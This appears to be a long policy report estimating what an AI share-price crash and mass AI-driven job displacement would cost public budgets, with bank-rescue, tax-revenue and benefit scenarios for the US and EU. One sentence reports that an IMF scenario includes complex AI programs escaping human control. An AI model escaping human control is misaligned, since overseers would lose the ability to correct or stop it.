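Nearly all of this evidence concerns banks, and an AI crash might start elsewhere. The 22 high-distress episodes do not include the American technology crash of 2000, the obvious precedent for a fall in AI shares. The median rescue cost of 6.7% of GDP is therefore a reasonable guide only if AI losses spread to banks or to other lenders that the government feels it has to save.

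Past losses of output and tax revenue are a better guide to an AI crash, because they depend on how deep the slump is, not where it began. Governments borrowed heavily in the pandemic even though no wave of banking crises followed, which Laeven and Valencia attribute to both stronger banks and public support. Even if its banks are safe, a government could see its debt rise by 10 or 20 percentage points of GDP in an AI crash.

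Governments are almost always willing to rescue banks, but they may be less willing to rescue investors in an AI crash. Officials save banks because payments and deposits depend on them, and the owners of data centres or the funds that lent to them have a weaker claim. If debt makes governments hesitate over ordinary stimulus but not over bank rescues, it could restrain them more in a crash that mostly hits shareholders, bondholders and construction firms than in a banking crisis.

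Romer and Romer's measure of monetary space also suits an earlier period. They treat a central bank as having room to act if its interest rate is above 1.25%, because the main obstacle in their sample was rates already near zero. In 2026 the obstacle is inflation, so a central bank could have plenty of room to cut by their definition and still be raising its rate.

None of these records contains a precedent for a displacement shock. They measure crises by financial trouble and lost output, so if AI replaced millions of workers while GDP grew, the measured output loss could be zero even as household incomes collapsed. The closest comparisons are crises that started outside finance. Most of the 13 crises that Laeven and Valencia recently added to their list began with shocks that left borrowers unable to repay, such as the fall in oil prices after 2014. Mass unemployment could damage banks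 in the same way, through mortgages and consumer loans.

In past crises, governments usually supported the economy at first and turned to austerity a year or two later. That much support is often enough to stop a bank run, but workers whose occupations have disappeared may need help for a decade.

### What would settle whether high debt binds

A better test would compare governments that faced the same shock but whose debts differed for reasons unrelated to how they had managed their budgets. The pandemic comes close, and it falls outside the years that Romer and Romer studied. In 2020 the American deficit was about twice as large as the euro area's relative to GDP, although the United States had more debt. This suggests that debt did not determine the response. To check, researchers would need to repeat the comparison for all 30 countries, adjust for the depth of each slump and for central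 banks' bond purchases, and separate governments with their own central bank from those without one.

Bond yields in the hours after a government announces an unexpected rescue or stimulus would be more direct evidence of whether debt limits spending. Debt would be a limit if yields rose much more in high-debt countries, and by enough to undo the benefit of the spending. If yields barely moved, high-debt governments that held back would mostly have done so by choice. Finance ministries' internal papers could show whether officials expected lenders to refuse, and how good their reasons were.

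Even then, Swagel's point would hold. If every government avoids the limit, there is little evidence of where it is. The fall in British bond prices in 2022 does not show where it is either, because forced sales deepened the fall and the government was not borrowing to contain a financial crisis.

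## How much of an AI crash governments would have to cover

Shareholders would bear most of the losses in an AI crash, and governments do not normally compensate shareholders. Governments would still pay indirectly, because households made poorer by the crash would spend less and tax receipts would fall. They would also pay directly if the losses reached lenders they felt they had to save, so the total cost depends heavily on how far the losses spread.

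### From share prices to spending and investment

In March 2026 the eight largest American technology companies were worth $22 trillion, or 36% of the S&P 500 index of large companies. The top eight made up only 15% at the peak of the dot-com boom, according to *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report by the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies. Six of today's eight either develop large language models or supply the companies that do, so a single disappointment with these models could hurt all six at once. About 60% of Americans own shares.

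*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, reports that the dot-com bust of 2000–02 took 80% off the Nasdaq and $8.3 trillion off the whole American stock market. It cites an estimate by Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-in-command, that a similar bust now could cost American households more than $20 trillion. Households typically cut their yearly spending by two to four cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. At three cents, spending would fall by $600 billion, or 1.9% of GDP. Gopinath expected lower spending to take about two percentage points off US growth.

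Investment would fall too. The five largest cloud companies planned to spend about $700 billion in 2026, equal to 2.2% of US GDP. If they halved that spending, construction firms and chip makers would lose orders, and some of the smaller companies that rent out computing power would close. Foreign suppliers would also be hurt. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were over 80% higher than a year earlier, as 凤凰网 reports, largely because of the AI boom.

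In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, thought a bust was possible but a systemic crisis unlikely. According to BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*, one reason was that AI investment had grown by less than 0.4% of US GDP since 2022, compared with 1.2% in the dot-com boom. That comparison is now out of date. The cloud companies spent roughly $400 billion in 2025, and the increase they plan for 2026 alone equals about 0.9% of GDP, although part of the money goes abroad.

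### Who holds the loans

The largest AI investors can absorb heavy losses. A senior Moody's official quoted by 凤凰网 says the big cloud companies entered this boom with plenty of cash. But they and their partners are borrowing more. Technology companies' share of the world's non-financial corporate bonds rose from 11.6% in 2024 to 16.7% in 2025, according to BriefGlance's *S&P Warns of AI Debt and Private Credit Risks in 2026 Outlook* (2026).

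IMF economists examined 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies financed one another. The deals involved about $300 billion of share purchases and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). More than two thirds of the funding was debt, which would still be owed if an AI laboratory could not keep its promise to buy computing power.

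The usual debt figures leave out leases that companies keep off their balance sheets. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts these leases at 113% of adjusted debt for five large technology companies. AI hardware lasts only four to six years, so companies prefer short leases. To reassure the lenders who finance the buildings, they may promise to make up the difference if a data centre is worth less than expected when the lease ends. Meta has given one such guarantee for $28 billion. Short-lived hardware is also poor security for a loan, because a lender who seizes five-year-old chips may be unable to sell them.

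Data-centre developers also borrow from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, put the whole private credit market at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024. Insurers and pension funds supply much of the money. Banks are exposed through credit lines to the private credit funds. The Board counts about $220 billion of these credit lines, and commercial estimates range from $270 billion to $500 billion. A 20% loss on them would cost banks $44 billion to $100 billion, which they could probably absorb.

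Private credit funds are also less vulnerable to runs than banks. The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks* reports that several large managers, including Blackstone and KKR, limited withdrawals in 2026 when investors became nervous. These limits trap investors' money, but they keep the funds from having to sell loans at any price. The IMF expected a "contained systemic impact", and its *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) ranked private credit as a less urgent weakness than high public debt.

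The larger danger is that banks have lent to many kinds of fund. American and European banks have $4.5 trillion of exposure to hedge funds, private credit and other non-bank lenders, about 9% of their loan books, according to IMF figures in a news article reposted by gonzaloraffoinfonews (2025). A 10% loss across all of this exposure would cost $450 billion. Losses on AI loans alone would be smaller, but forced selling could spread them to other assets.

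### Why a crash financed by debt costs the state more

An investor who pays $100 for shares that fall to $50 bears the $50 loss alone. A bank typically funds $100 of loans with about $90 of other people's money and $10 of its own. If the loans lose $15, it cannot repay everyone. Depositors and other lenders have a reason to withdraw their money before the loss is certain, and if the bank has to sell assets to pay them, it pushes down prices for everyone else. The state has insured many of the deposits, so it usually intervenes.

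This is why the dot-com bust cost governments much less than the financial crisis. The $8.3 trillion loss on shares contributed to a mild recession, but no wave of bank rescues followed, even though some heavily indebted telecoms companies went bankrupt. American subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit, totalled only about $1.3 trillion in 2007. But highly indebted institutions held them, often through securities that few people understood, and the federal government provided trillions of dollars in loans, guarantees and purchases. Household wealth fell by $17 trillion and nearly 9 million people lost their jobs.

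AI finance is between the two. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years, and that companies would raise about half of this from outside, mostly as debt. That would be around $2.5 trillion, or 8% of current US GDP, compared with about 9% for subprime mortgages in 2007. However, the AI debt will build up over several years and lenders around the world will hold it. Microsoft or Alphabet can also repay a loan from other profits if a data centre earns nothing, which a subprime borrower could not do.

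### What official scenarios assume

Of the scenarios below, the IMF's first two concern AI directly. The others test whether banks could survive a severe recession, whatever its cause.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter credit | Global growth 0.4% lower than the baseline |
| IMF, October 2026 | AI or its profits disappoint; US investment, shares and the dollar fall | Up to 1.3 points off global growth in 2028 |
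| IMF bank test, October 2026 | Severe stress on banks worldwide | Banks with 22% of global bank assets fall below capital limits, up from 18% a year earlier |
| Federal Reserve, 2025 | US shares fall by 50%, unemployment reaches 10%, GDP falls by 7.8% | Large banks lose about $550 billion but stay above minimum capital |
| Bank of England, 2025 | UK GDP falls by 5%, unemployment reaches 8.5%, the central bank's rate rises to 8% | Major banks stay above minimum capital |

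The IMF's main forecast already assumes that AI demand will grow more slowly (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*), so the October 2026 scenario describes damage beyond an ordinary slowdown. It also includes two unusual events that could make investors lose confidence in AI: complex programs escaping human control, or someone using them for a devastating cyberattack.

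According to 耿 and 刘 (2026), in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* ("IMF calls for action against three major risks to financial stability"), the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2026 finds that the danger from a fall in AI shares comes from weaknesses that could amplify it, such as borrowing and concentrated holdings. The report does not treat the fall in itself as a financial crisis. The Federal Reserve's test supports this. If the largest American banks can survive a 50% fall in shares and 10% unemployment, an AI crash would have to do most of its damage through other lenders to cause a financial crisis like the one in 2008.

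Public debt is one of those amplifiers. Vamvakidis and Wu point out that a rise in government bond yields would lower the value of AI companies, because investors compare future profits with what a safe bond pays. It would also reduce the value of bonds that funds have pledged as collateral. A crash that began this way would come when borrowing was already expensive for governments, without the fall in yields that helped them in 2008.

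### The sell-off of October to December 2026

The fall in AI shares in late 2026 tested the first steps in this chain. In mid-October, worries about borrowing costs and the profits of AI laboratories pushed down chip shares and the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. Two Australian data-centre companies postponed their stock market listings. By 5 November the Nasdaq was about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). On 4 December it was slightly lower still. An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November.

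If the eight largest technology companies fell as far from their March value as the Nasdaq did, shareholders would lose about $2.7 trillion. Even if American households bore the whole loss, they would cut their spending by only about $80 billion, or 0.25% of GDP, assuming they spent three cents less for each dollar lost. This is smaller than any of the official scenarios.

Investors probably wouldn't have expected the Federal Reserve to raise its interest rate in December if they had thought large banks were in danger. But the sell-off came while the cloud companies were still building, so it is weak evidence of what would happen to lenders if construction stopped. Loan problems also take longer to appear than falls in share prices, because a borrower can keep paying interest for months after its prospects worsen.

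### A rough bill for the United States

The estimate below covers the cost to public budgets over four years, with GDP at $32 trillion. It uses the IMF's figure for the value of the stock market, 226% of GDP, and assumes American households bear a little over half of any fall.

In the low case, shares fall by 20%. Households lose about $8 trillion and cut spending by 0.8% of GDP, and slightly lower investment brings the fall in output to 1%. In the middle case, shares fall by about half. Households lose roughly $20 trillion and cut spending by 1.9% of GDP. Cloud companies also halve their investment. If half of the lost investment would have gone on imports, output falls by another 0.6% of GDP, bringing the total fall to 2.5%. In the high case, losses spread through the financial system, and the slump is as deep as in the median banking crisis in a rich country.

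Under the rule that Romer and Romer used, each 1% of lost output worsens the budget by 0.4% of GDP. Revenue from capital-gains tax, which people pay when they sell shares and other assets at a profit, falls further than output. It fell from $127 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002, and from $137 billion in 2007 to $37 billion in 2009, according to Treasury figures. The estimate assumes that this tax now brings in 1% of GDP and that its revenue falls by 30%, 60% or 75%.

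| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output below its normal path | 1% for two years | 2.5% for three years | 8% for four years |
| Automatic rise in deficits (% of GDP) | 0.8 | 3.0 | 12.8 |
| Lost capital-gains tax (% of GDP) | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Net rescue cost (% of GDP) | 0 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Total (% of GDP) | 1.4 | 5.3 | 19.1 |
| Total in dollars | $450 billion | $1.7 trillion | $6.1 trillion |

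The middle case assumes that the government lends 2% of GDP to rescue struggling lenders and recovers three quarters of it. The high case uses the median net cost of past rescues in rich countries. If it used the median gross cost, 6.7% of GDP, the government would have to find 22.5% of GDP in total before it recovered anything.

The totals leave out any stimulus Congress might add, which could easily double the middle figure. They also leave out the effect of a smaller economy on the debt ratio. With federal debt at 100% of GDP, output 2.5% below normal raises the ratio by about 2.6 points, and output 8% below normal raises it by almost 9. But the table counts some of the lost capital-gains tax twice, because the rule for automatic deficits already includes it. Lower interest rates could also save the government money.

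The IMF's October 2026 scenario probably falls between the low and middle cases for the United States. The IMF expects growth of 2.3% in 2027, which the middle case would reduce to about zero for a year. The high case is possible but needs a chain of failures that the bank tests suggest is unlikely. A government that could not afford the high case could still afford the low and middle cases.

In all three cases, rescues account for less than a fifth of the bill. The government would have to cover the rest even if it rescued no companies.

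### Whether to rescue AI companies

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure. She cited AI's importance to the economy and the need to stay ahead of China. A federal guarantee would make loans for data centres cheaper. Friar withdrew the remark after a public outcry, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres.

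Friar was talking about cheaper finance during a boom, not emergency support in a crash. The case for emergency support is that a sound company may be unable to refinance its debts when lenders are frightened. If it fails, its suppliers and lenders may fail too, and the state loses tax revenue from all of them. Under the estimate's rule, a rescue with a net cost of 0.5% of GDP pays for itself if it prevents the loss of 1.25% of one year's output. Supporters also argue that the United States would lose ground to China if its AI companies collapsed.

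Matthew Scherer, who wrote the report for the Open Markets Institute, rejects each of these arguments. Scherer does not think the AI industry is strategically important or vital to the American economy. He argues that the failure of technology companies would not spread the way bank failures do, and that other policies could deal better with the harm to the wider economy. He also warns about hidden bailouts, such as relief from taxes or legal obligations, which may attract less attention than a loan guarantee or a purchase of shares.

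The claim that AI is not strategically important is the weakest of these. Vamvakidis and Wu, for example, expect advanced AI models to speed up both cyberattacks and the defences against them. But if an AI company goes bankrupt, its data centres, chips and models still exist, and a new owner can buy them cheaply and keep them running. A government worried about China could make sure this happens without repaying the people who lost money.

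Ramzanali also opposes bailouts for AI companies, related technology companies and the financial firms that backed them, and proposes eight things that Congress could do instead:

- curb circular investments, opaque debt and subsidies that encourage overbuilding
- prosecute fraud
- turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud
- pay for AI research that companies stop funding
- expand unemployment insurance, remove work requirements, create public jobs in digital work and limit the surveillance of workers
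- separate the ownership of AI models from the ownership of data centres, much as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking
- regulate large digital companies like utilities, under a new agency
- ban business models that depend on surveillance, such as targeted advertising

Several of these policies would cost money, so the government would still have to spend on a response even if it refused a bailout. Others, such as the ban on targeted advertising, have little to do with a crash and would take effect too slowly to soften one. If Congress helped companies anyway, Ramzanali would want the public to receive something in return, such as shares.

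Scherer thinks an AI bust would spread much less than a banking crisis, but Ramzanali thinks it might spread as the 2008 crisis did and threaten insurers and investment funds. If Ramzanali is right, refusing to help financial firms would be much harder, because their failure would hurt the savers and workers the proposals are meant to protect. A government could partly resolve this conflict by protecting policyholders and depositors while letting the owners of a failed insurer or bank lose their entire investment.

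### Why a refusal may not be believed

The main economic argument against bailouts is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the losses. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and has an even chance of being worth $160 million or $20 million. On average it is worth $90 million, so a sensible investor would not build it. If the state promises to cover any shortfall below $80 million, the data centre is worth $120 million on average to the investor, who builds it. The public then has an even chance of paying $60 million.

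A government can try to discourage risky investment by announcing in advance that it will not rescue anyone. But after a crash, the data centres have already been built, so the only immediate effect of refusing a rescue is to make the slump worse. Investors can foresee that the government will be tempted to change its mind, so they may keep taking risks. Economists call this time inconsistency.

After Friar's remark, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI because other companies would replace any that failed. Within weeks he also wrote that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. Scherer reads this second statement as an early hint of a bailout. Sacks did not ask for one, but a lender could reasonably conclude from the statement that the government would find a collapse hard to accept.

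Past crises give lenders more reason than technology companies to expect help. In September 2008 the American authorities let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail but rescued the insurer AIG the next day. Governments almost always supported their financial systems in the severe crises that Romer and Romer studied. There is much less precedent for rescuing technology companies, thousands of which disappeared in the dot-com bust. Governments would therefore be more believable if they said they would not rescue AI companies than if they said the same about the banks or insurers that lent to them.

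A refusal to rescue AI companies is also more believable if it would not cause a disaster. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend limiting how much banks can lend to AI and private credit and making banks hold more capital against those loans. If an AI company's failure could not bring down a bank, the government would have less reason to save the company, and lenders would be less likely to expect a rescue.

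### What data would narrow the range

Most of the gap between the middle and high cases depends on whether AI losses would spread through the financial system. To judge this, regulators would need to know who has lent to each large data-centre project, including through private credit funds and the separate companies that hold off-balance-sheet debt. They would also need to know how much those lenders have borrowed themselves. The Bank of England is running an exercise with banks, insurers and funds to see how private markets would behave in a severe downturn, and expects to publish the results in early 2027.

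The prices that used AI chips and half-finished data centres fetch in bankruptcy sales would show how much lenders could recover. If lenders recovered 70% of a defaulted loan instead of 30%, their losses would fall by more than half.

For the low and middle cases, tax authorities and statistical agencies could produce the most useful figures now, including how much capital-gains tax comes from AI shares and how much of the cloud companies' investment is spent on imports. If imports made up three quarters of that investment instead of half, halving the investment would reduce US output by about 0.3% instead of 0.6%, and exporters in Asia would bear more of the loss.

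## What large-scale job loss would cost in benefits and lost tax revenue

When AI takes over people's work, a government supports those who have lost their wages and no longer collects the tax that they and their employers paid on those wages. Both costs can continue while the economy grows, and the government loses the tax revenue whether or not it decides to help.

### The Yale estimates of support

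The Budget Lab at Yale, a US economic policy research centre, estimated in May 2026 how support for displaced workers would affect federal debt. Axios reports that its economists used forecasts from a survey of economists, technologists and others in a small model of the US economy. In the AI scenarios, productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% a year over the past decade.

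| Scenario | US debt in 2035 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| No AI surge | 118 |
| AI surge, full employment | 100.3 |
| AI surge, smaller labour force, support of $5,500 a year per displaced worker | 108 |
| AI surge, smaller labour force, support of about $42,000 a year | 112 |

The lower amount is what the United States now spends per unemployed worker, and the higher is what it spends per retiree (Angelo 2026, *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis*). Even with generous support, debt in 2035 is 6 points lower than it would be without AI, although Angelo presents the result as a choice between stabilising the debt and supporting displaced workers.

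The surge lowers the debt ratio by nearly 18 points. Job losses with modest support add back almost 8 points, and generous support adds another 4. In these estimates, having fewer people in work therefore offsets more of the improvement than the more generous payments do.

We can also use those last 4 points to estimate roughly how many people the Yale economists had in mind. Four percent of GDP in 2035 will be about $1.8 trillion. At an extra $36,900 per person per year, that would support about 5 million people at a time for nine years, ignoring interest. Displacing many more people could cancel the whole gain from AI.

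### An example with 17 million displaced workers

The US labour force is about 170 million people. Suppose AI displaces 10% of them, or 17 million, and they stay out of work. This is more severe than the most extreme scenario that Dynan and colleagues examine, in which the number of workers falls by 6% after 30 years.

These estimates assume that each displaced worker earned $70,000 a year. Payroll taxes are about 15% of pay, including the employer's half, and federal income tax is roughly another 9% for a single person on that salary. The federal government would therefore lose about $16,800 a year per worker. The table uses the two Yale support levels and a GDP of $32 trillion.

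| Cost per year | Support of $5,500 | Support of $42,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | $94 billion (0.3% of GDP) | $721 billion (2.3%) |
| Lost payroll and income tax | $286 billion (0.9%) | $286 billion (0.9%) |
| Total | $379 billion (1.2%) | $1,006 billion (3.1%) |
| Total if all the saved wages become profits and bear 15% tax | $201 billion (0.6%) | $828 billion (2.6%) |

With modest support, the lost tax is three times as large as the support, so a government that refused to help would still bear most of the cost. The last row uses Dynan and colleagues' tax rate on capital income. It is close to a best case because employers have to pay for the AI, some of that money goes abroad, and competition may turn part of the saving into lower prices instead of profits.

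The table leaves out state taxes and health care. Many Americans get health insurance through their employers, and Dynan and colleagues expect that large job losses would put pressure on the government to expand public insurance. Every extra $1,000 in annual spending per displaced worker would cost $17 billion a year.

Under current law, support would soon run out. American unemployment insurance generally pays about half of a person's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Without the cap, someone who had earned $70,000 a year would receive $17,500 and then nothing. If millions of people never found work again, spending on unemployment insurance would be high for half a year and then fall as benefits expired, leaving households to bear the loss.

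Dynan and colleagues also estimate the cost of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Paying each person $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, or about 16% of GDP. That is seven times the cost of generous support in the example, mostly because people who had kept their jobs would also receive the payments.

### Comparison with the pandemic

The United States paid nearly $900 billion in unemployment benefits in 2020 and 2021, including about $540 billion, or 2.5% of GDP, in 2020. Congress added up to $600 a week to ordinary benefits and extended them to self-employed and gig workers. The extra programmes ended in September 2021.

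Generous support for 17 million people would cost a similar share of GDP each year and would pass the pandemic total after 15 months. Modest support would take more than nine years to reach it. The pandemic therefore shows that the United States can pay for generous support for a year or two, but not that it could keep paying for a decade.

### How long people stay out of work

The example counts people who are out of work at the same time, and they can be far fewer than all those who lose their jobs. If 17 million people lost their jobs evenly over ten years and each took two years to find another, about 3.4 million would need support at any one time. Generous support for them would cost $144 billion a year, or 0.45% of GDP. If none of the 17 million found work, the annual cost would keep rising and reach $721 billion by the end of the decade.

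Past technological and trade shocks suggest that many people who lose their jobs do not recover quickly. In the research that Dynan and colleagues review, places hit hard by Chinese imports in the 2000s eventually regained their employment, but the jobs went almost entirely to people new to the local labour market rather than to those who had lost work. A decade after American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working.

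People who find new jobs may still pay less tax than before. If all 17 million returned to work at 20% lower pay, the government would lose about $57 billion a year in revenue at the combined 24% tax rate used above. This is much less than the cost if they stayed unemployed, so getting people back to work helps the budget even when the new jobs pay less.

### Tax revenue when income moves to capital

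In July 2026, the Yale economists separately estimated that federal revenue in 2030 would be $216 billion higher if AI raised GDP growth to 3.3% a year while the labour share fell, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*. If AI added only slightly to growth, revenue would barely change. The CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion for 2030, about ten times the larger revenue gain.

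The shift of income from labour to capital roughly halves the extra tax revenue from growth, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America’s debt?*, so with a stable labour share the gain would be around $430 billion instead of $216 billion. If the same growth left 17 million people out of work, the $216 billion would pay for about $12,700 each, which is more than twice the modest support level but less than a third of the generous one.

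The government collects little from capital because owners can delay the tax on gains and hold much of their capital through retirement accounts and charitable endowments that pay little or no tax. The official rates on capital and wages are similar. A shareholder who bore the company tax and the top 23.8% rate on long-term gains in full would face a combined rate of about 40%, compared with a top federal rate of 37% on wages. But Bove cites a 2024 study by the US tax authority that put the effective rate on capital gains at about 5%. Congress could therefore collect more by changing what it taxes and when, without raising the official rates. Reason points out that AI may also help the tax authority find unpaid tax.

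ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, opposes changing the tax base in advance. It used a simple model to estimate how far labour's share of income would have to fall before tax revenue fell too. ITIF considers such a fall highly unlikely because it expects most displaced workers to move to new occupations, as they have after earlier technological changes.

A similar calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose workers receive 60% of income and pay 25% of it in tax, while owners of capital pay 15%. Revenue is then 21% of GDP. If AI makes the economy 5% larger, revenue in dollars rises unless the labour share falls to 50% or lower. A fall of 10 percentage points would be about twice the fall in companies' labour share worldwide between 1975 and 2012.

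But a government can collect more money and still have a larger deficit if its costs grow faster than its revenue. *Government size and automation* (Casas and Torres, 2022) finds that tax revenue falls relative to output as automation increases, because the technology replaces workers, and taxes on their wages had provided much of the revenue. Unless spending also falls relative to output, the budget balance worsens.

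The historical evidence is less consistent. In *Automation and taxation*, Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2024) found that the spread of industrial robots was associated with lower tax revenue before 2008, but that the effect then faded. Information and communication technologies had a weak negative effect on revenue throughout the period. Before 2008, robots were also associated with lower output and lower income for both workers and owners of capital. The study therefore gives only limited support to forecasts in which AI raises output and shifts income from labour to capital.

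### What happens to European budgets if AI takes over more tasks

Whether costs grow faster than revenue depends heavily on public services. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model this for the European Union, where governments tax wages more heavily than capital and pay for most health care and education. They measure everything as a share of value added, which is roughly GDP before consumption taxes. Their equation for the primary deficit is:

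deficit = public services − labour tax rate × labour share − capital tax rate × capital share − consumption tax rate × private consumption − other taxes net of other spending

In 2023 public services took 18.3% of value added in the EU, and private consumption accounts for the remaining 81.7% in the model. Workers received 51.9% and paid 37% of it in tax and social contributions. Owners of capital received 48.1% and paid 19.6%. The tax rate on consumption was also 19.6%. Without the last term, the equation gives:

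18.3 − 19.2 − 9.4 − 16.0 = −26.3

The taxes therefore exceed the cost of the services by 26.3% of value added, and the difference helps pay for pensions, other cash benefits and the rest of government spending.

Automation affects the deficit through two channels, the first of which is the tax base. Each percentage point of income that moves from labour to capital costs the government 0.174 points, the difference between the tax rates on labour and capital. In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, AI takes over another 5% of private-sector tasks and another 2.5% of public-service tasks. Labour's share of income falls by about 4.5 points, which adds 0.79 points to the deficit.

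The second channel is the cost of public services. Automation raises wages by 2.8% in this scenario, and services such as teaching and nursing use a lot of labour, so their unit cost rises by 1.5% relative to other goods. This effect, which economists call Baumol's cost disease, adds less than 0.1 points to the deficit.

The overall result depends on how much the government lets services grow:

| Public services | Growth in services | Growth in output | Change in deficit (points of value added) |
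|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pace with demand | 11.3% | 12.3% | +0.87 |
| Stay the same in real terms | 0% | 14.0% | −1.54 |

Services could grow by 7.3% without changing the deficit. Voters in a richer country may well want more than that. For the same reason, Dynan and colleagues doubted that US spending would lag behind growth.

An increase of 0.87 points is significant but manageable. It is about two thirds of the rise in public spending that the European Commission expects ageing to cause between 2022 and 2070. The increase ranges from 0.4 points in Luxembourg, where the gap between labour and capital taxes is about 7 percentage points, to 1.4 in Slovakia, where the gap is 29.

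Automating public services faster would not stop the deficit from rising if those services kept pace with demand. The deficit rises by 0.83 points with no automation in the public sector and by 0.92 points with as much as in the private sector. The increase is larger with automation because the extra income goes to owners of capital and economic growth raises demand for services. Faster automation does help if the government holds services fixed.

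Cash benefits amount to 17.6% of value added, and in the main calculation they grow as fast as the economy. If they rose only as fast as wages, their share would fall by 1.5 percentage points, more than offsetting the increase in the deficit. But pensioners and other claimants would then fall behind as the country became richer. The calculation also assumes that AI does not increase the number of claimants.

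Bastani and colleagues assume that people whose tasks AI takes over always find other work, so the deficit in their model rises only because income moves to capital. They acknowledge that leaving out unemployment likely makes their results understate the pressure on budgets.

If a tenth of wage income disappeared while total output stayed the same, the labour share would fall by roughly 5.2 percentage points, which would reduce tax revenue by about 0.9% of output. Replacing half of the lost wages would cost roughly another 2.6%. The total of 3.5% is about four times the increase in the main scenario, and most of it is income support.

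Wages could also fall before they rise. The main scenario assumes that firms can get as much capital as they want at the current cost. If capital cannot grow at first, wages drop by 9% to 10%, because displaced workers compete for the tasks that remain. The deficit then rises by 0.47 points if services keep pace with demand.

### When foreign companies own the AI

Europe buys much of its AI from American companies, so the profits from automation may go abroad. Bastani and colleagues examine a case in which foreign investors own all the capital that automation adds. If each country taxes only the capital income of its own residents, the deficit rises by 2.9 points, even if the government holds public services fixed. The country loses tax on the profits and on the goods its residents would have bought with them.

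If governments instead tax capital income where firms use the capital, the deficit rises by only 0.8 points when services keep pace with demand and by 0.2 when they stay fixed. The right to tax foreign owners is therefore worth more than 2% of value added a year in this scenario. However, Bastani and colleagues do not model how foreign owners would respond. These owners might demand a higher return, which would make AI more expensive.

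### If wages stop being the main tax base

A loss of a few points in the labour share is small compared with what some economists think could happen. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, argue that machines able to do virtually all economically valuable work may gradually erode the two main things governments tax today, labour income and human consumption.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, restate Korinek and Lockwood's formula for the most revenue that a government could raise from taxes on labour:

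maximum labour tax revenue as a share of GDP = labour share / (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how strongly taxable wages shrink when the tax rate goes up. If ε is 0.5 and the labour share is 60%, the most a government could collect from wages is 46% of GDP, far above what governments collect now. That maximum falls to 19%, close to the EU's current labour tax revenue, only when the labour share drops to about 21%. To collect that much, the government would have to take about 90% of the pay of everyone still working, and tax increases would become politically impossible well before the rate reached that level.

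Korinek and Lockwood find that taxes on consumption could become the main source of revenue once AI displaces labour, since people would still buy goods and services. Relying on these taxes would be harder for a country that imports its AI, because some of the consumption would take place where the AI's owners live.

In a summary published by Brookings, they also describe a more distant stage in which AI systems might run companies by themselves and reinvest most of the surplus in data centres and power plants, leaving little taxable profit and little human consumption to tax. They present this as a hypothetical case for testing tax systems.

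### Why borrowing cannot pay for a permanent loss of jobs

In a recession, a government borrows because it expects tax revenue to recover and benefit claims to fall. If the deficit is larger by 3% of GDP for two years, debt rises by about 6% of GDP and then stops rising. Even if the interest rate is one percentage point above the growth rate, the government needs only an extra 0.06% of GDP a year to keep that debt from growing as a share of GDP.

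If the jobs do not come back, the extra deficit continues. Generous support and lost tax revenue for 17 million people would add about 31 percentage points to the debt-to-GDP ratio over ten years, and another 31 over the next ten, assuming the interest rate on the debt equals the economy's growth rate. To prevent this, the government would have to raise taxes or cut spending by a total of 3.1% of GDP a year, which is almost a fifth of current federal revenue.

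Growth from AI could cover some of this cost. In the earlier example, faster growth allowed a country to run a primary deficit of 1.9% of GDP indefinitely. If its budget were otherwise balanced, it could pay the 1.2% cost of the modest case without new taxes, but not the 3.1% cost of the generous one. The United States starts with a large deficit, so it has already used this borrowing capacity.

Borrowing can still give a government time to decide. If it borrowed for ten years before closing a gap of 3.1% of GDP, and the interest rate on its debt were one percentage point above the economy's growth rate, the extra debt would increase the permanent tax rises or spending cuts needed to about 3.4% of GDP. The government can afford this delay as long as lenders believe that it will eventually make those changes.

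The government may not know at first whether the job losses are temporary or permanent, because during the first year mass displacement would look much like an ordinary recession, with rising unemployment and falling tax receipts. Raising taxes at that point would deepen a temporary slump. Ordinary stimulus might create some new jobs, but it could not bring back those that AI does more cheaply. One sign of permanent displacement would be strong output and profits while unemployed people still could not find work.

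Supporting people who lose their jobs would cost far more per person if they were young. A 60-year-old needs help for a few years before drawing a pension that the state would have paid anyway, while a 30-year-old could need it for more than three decades.

### The evidence on jobs and the labour share

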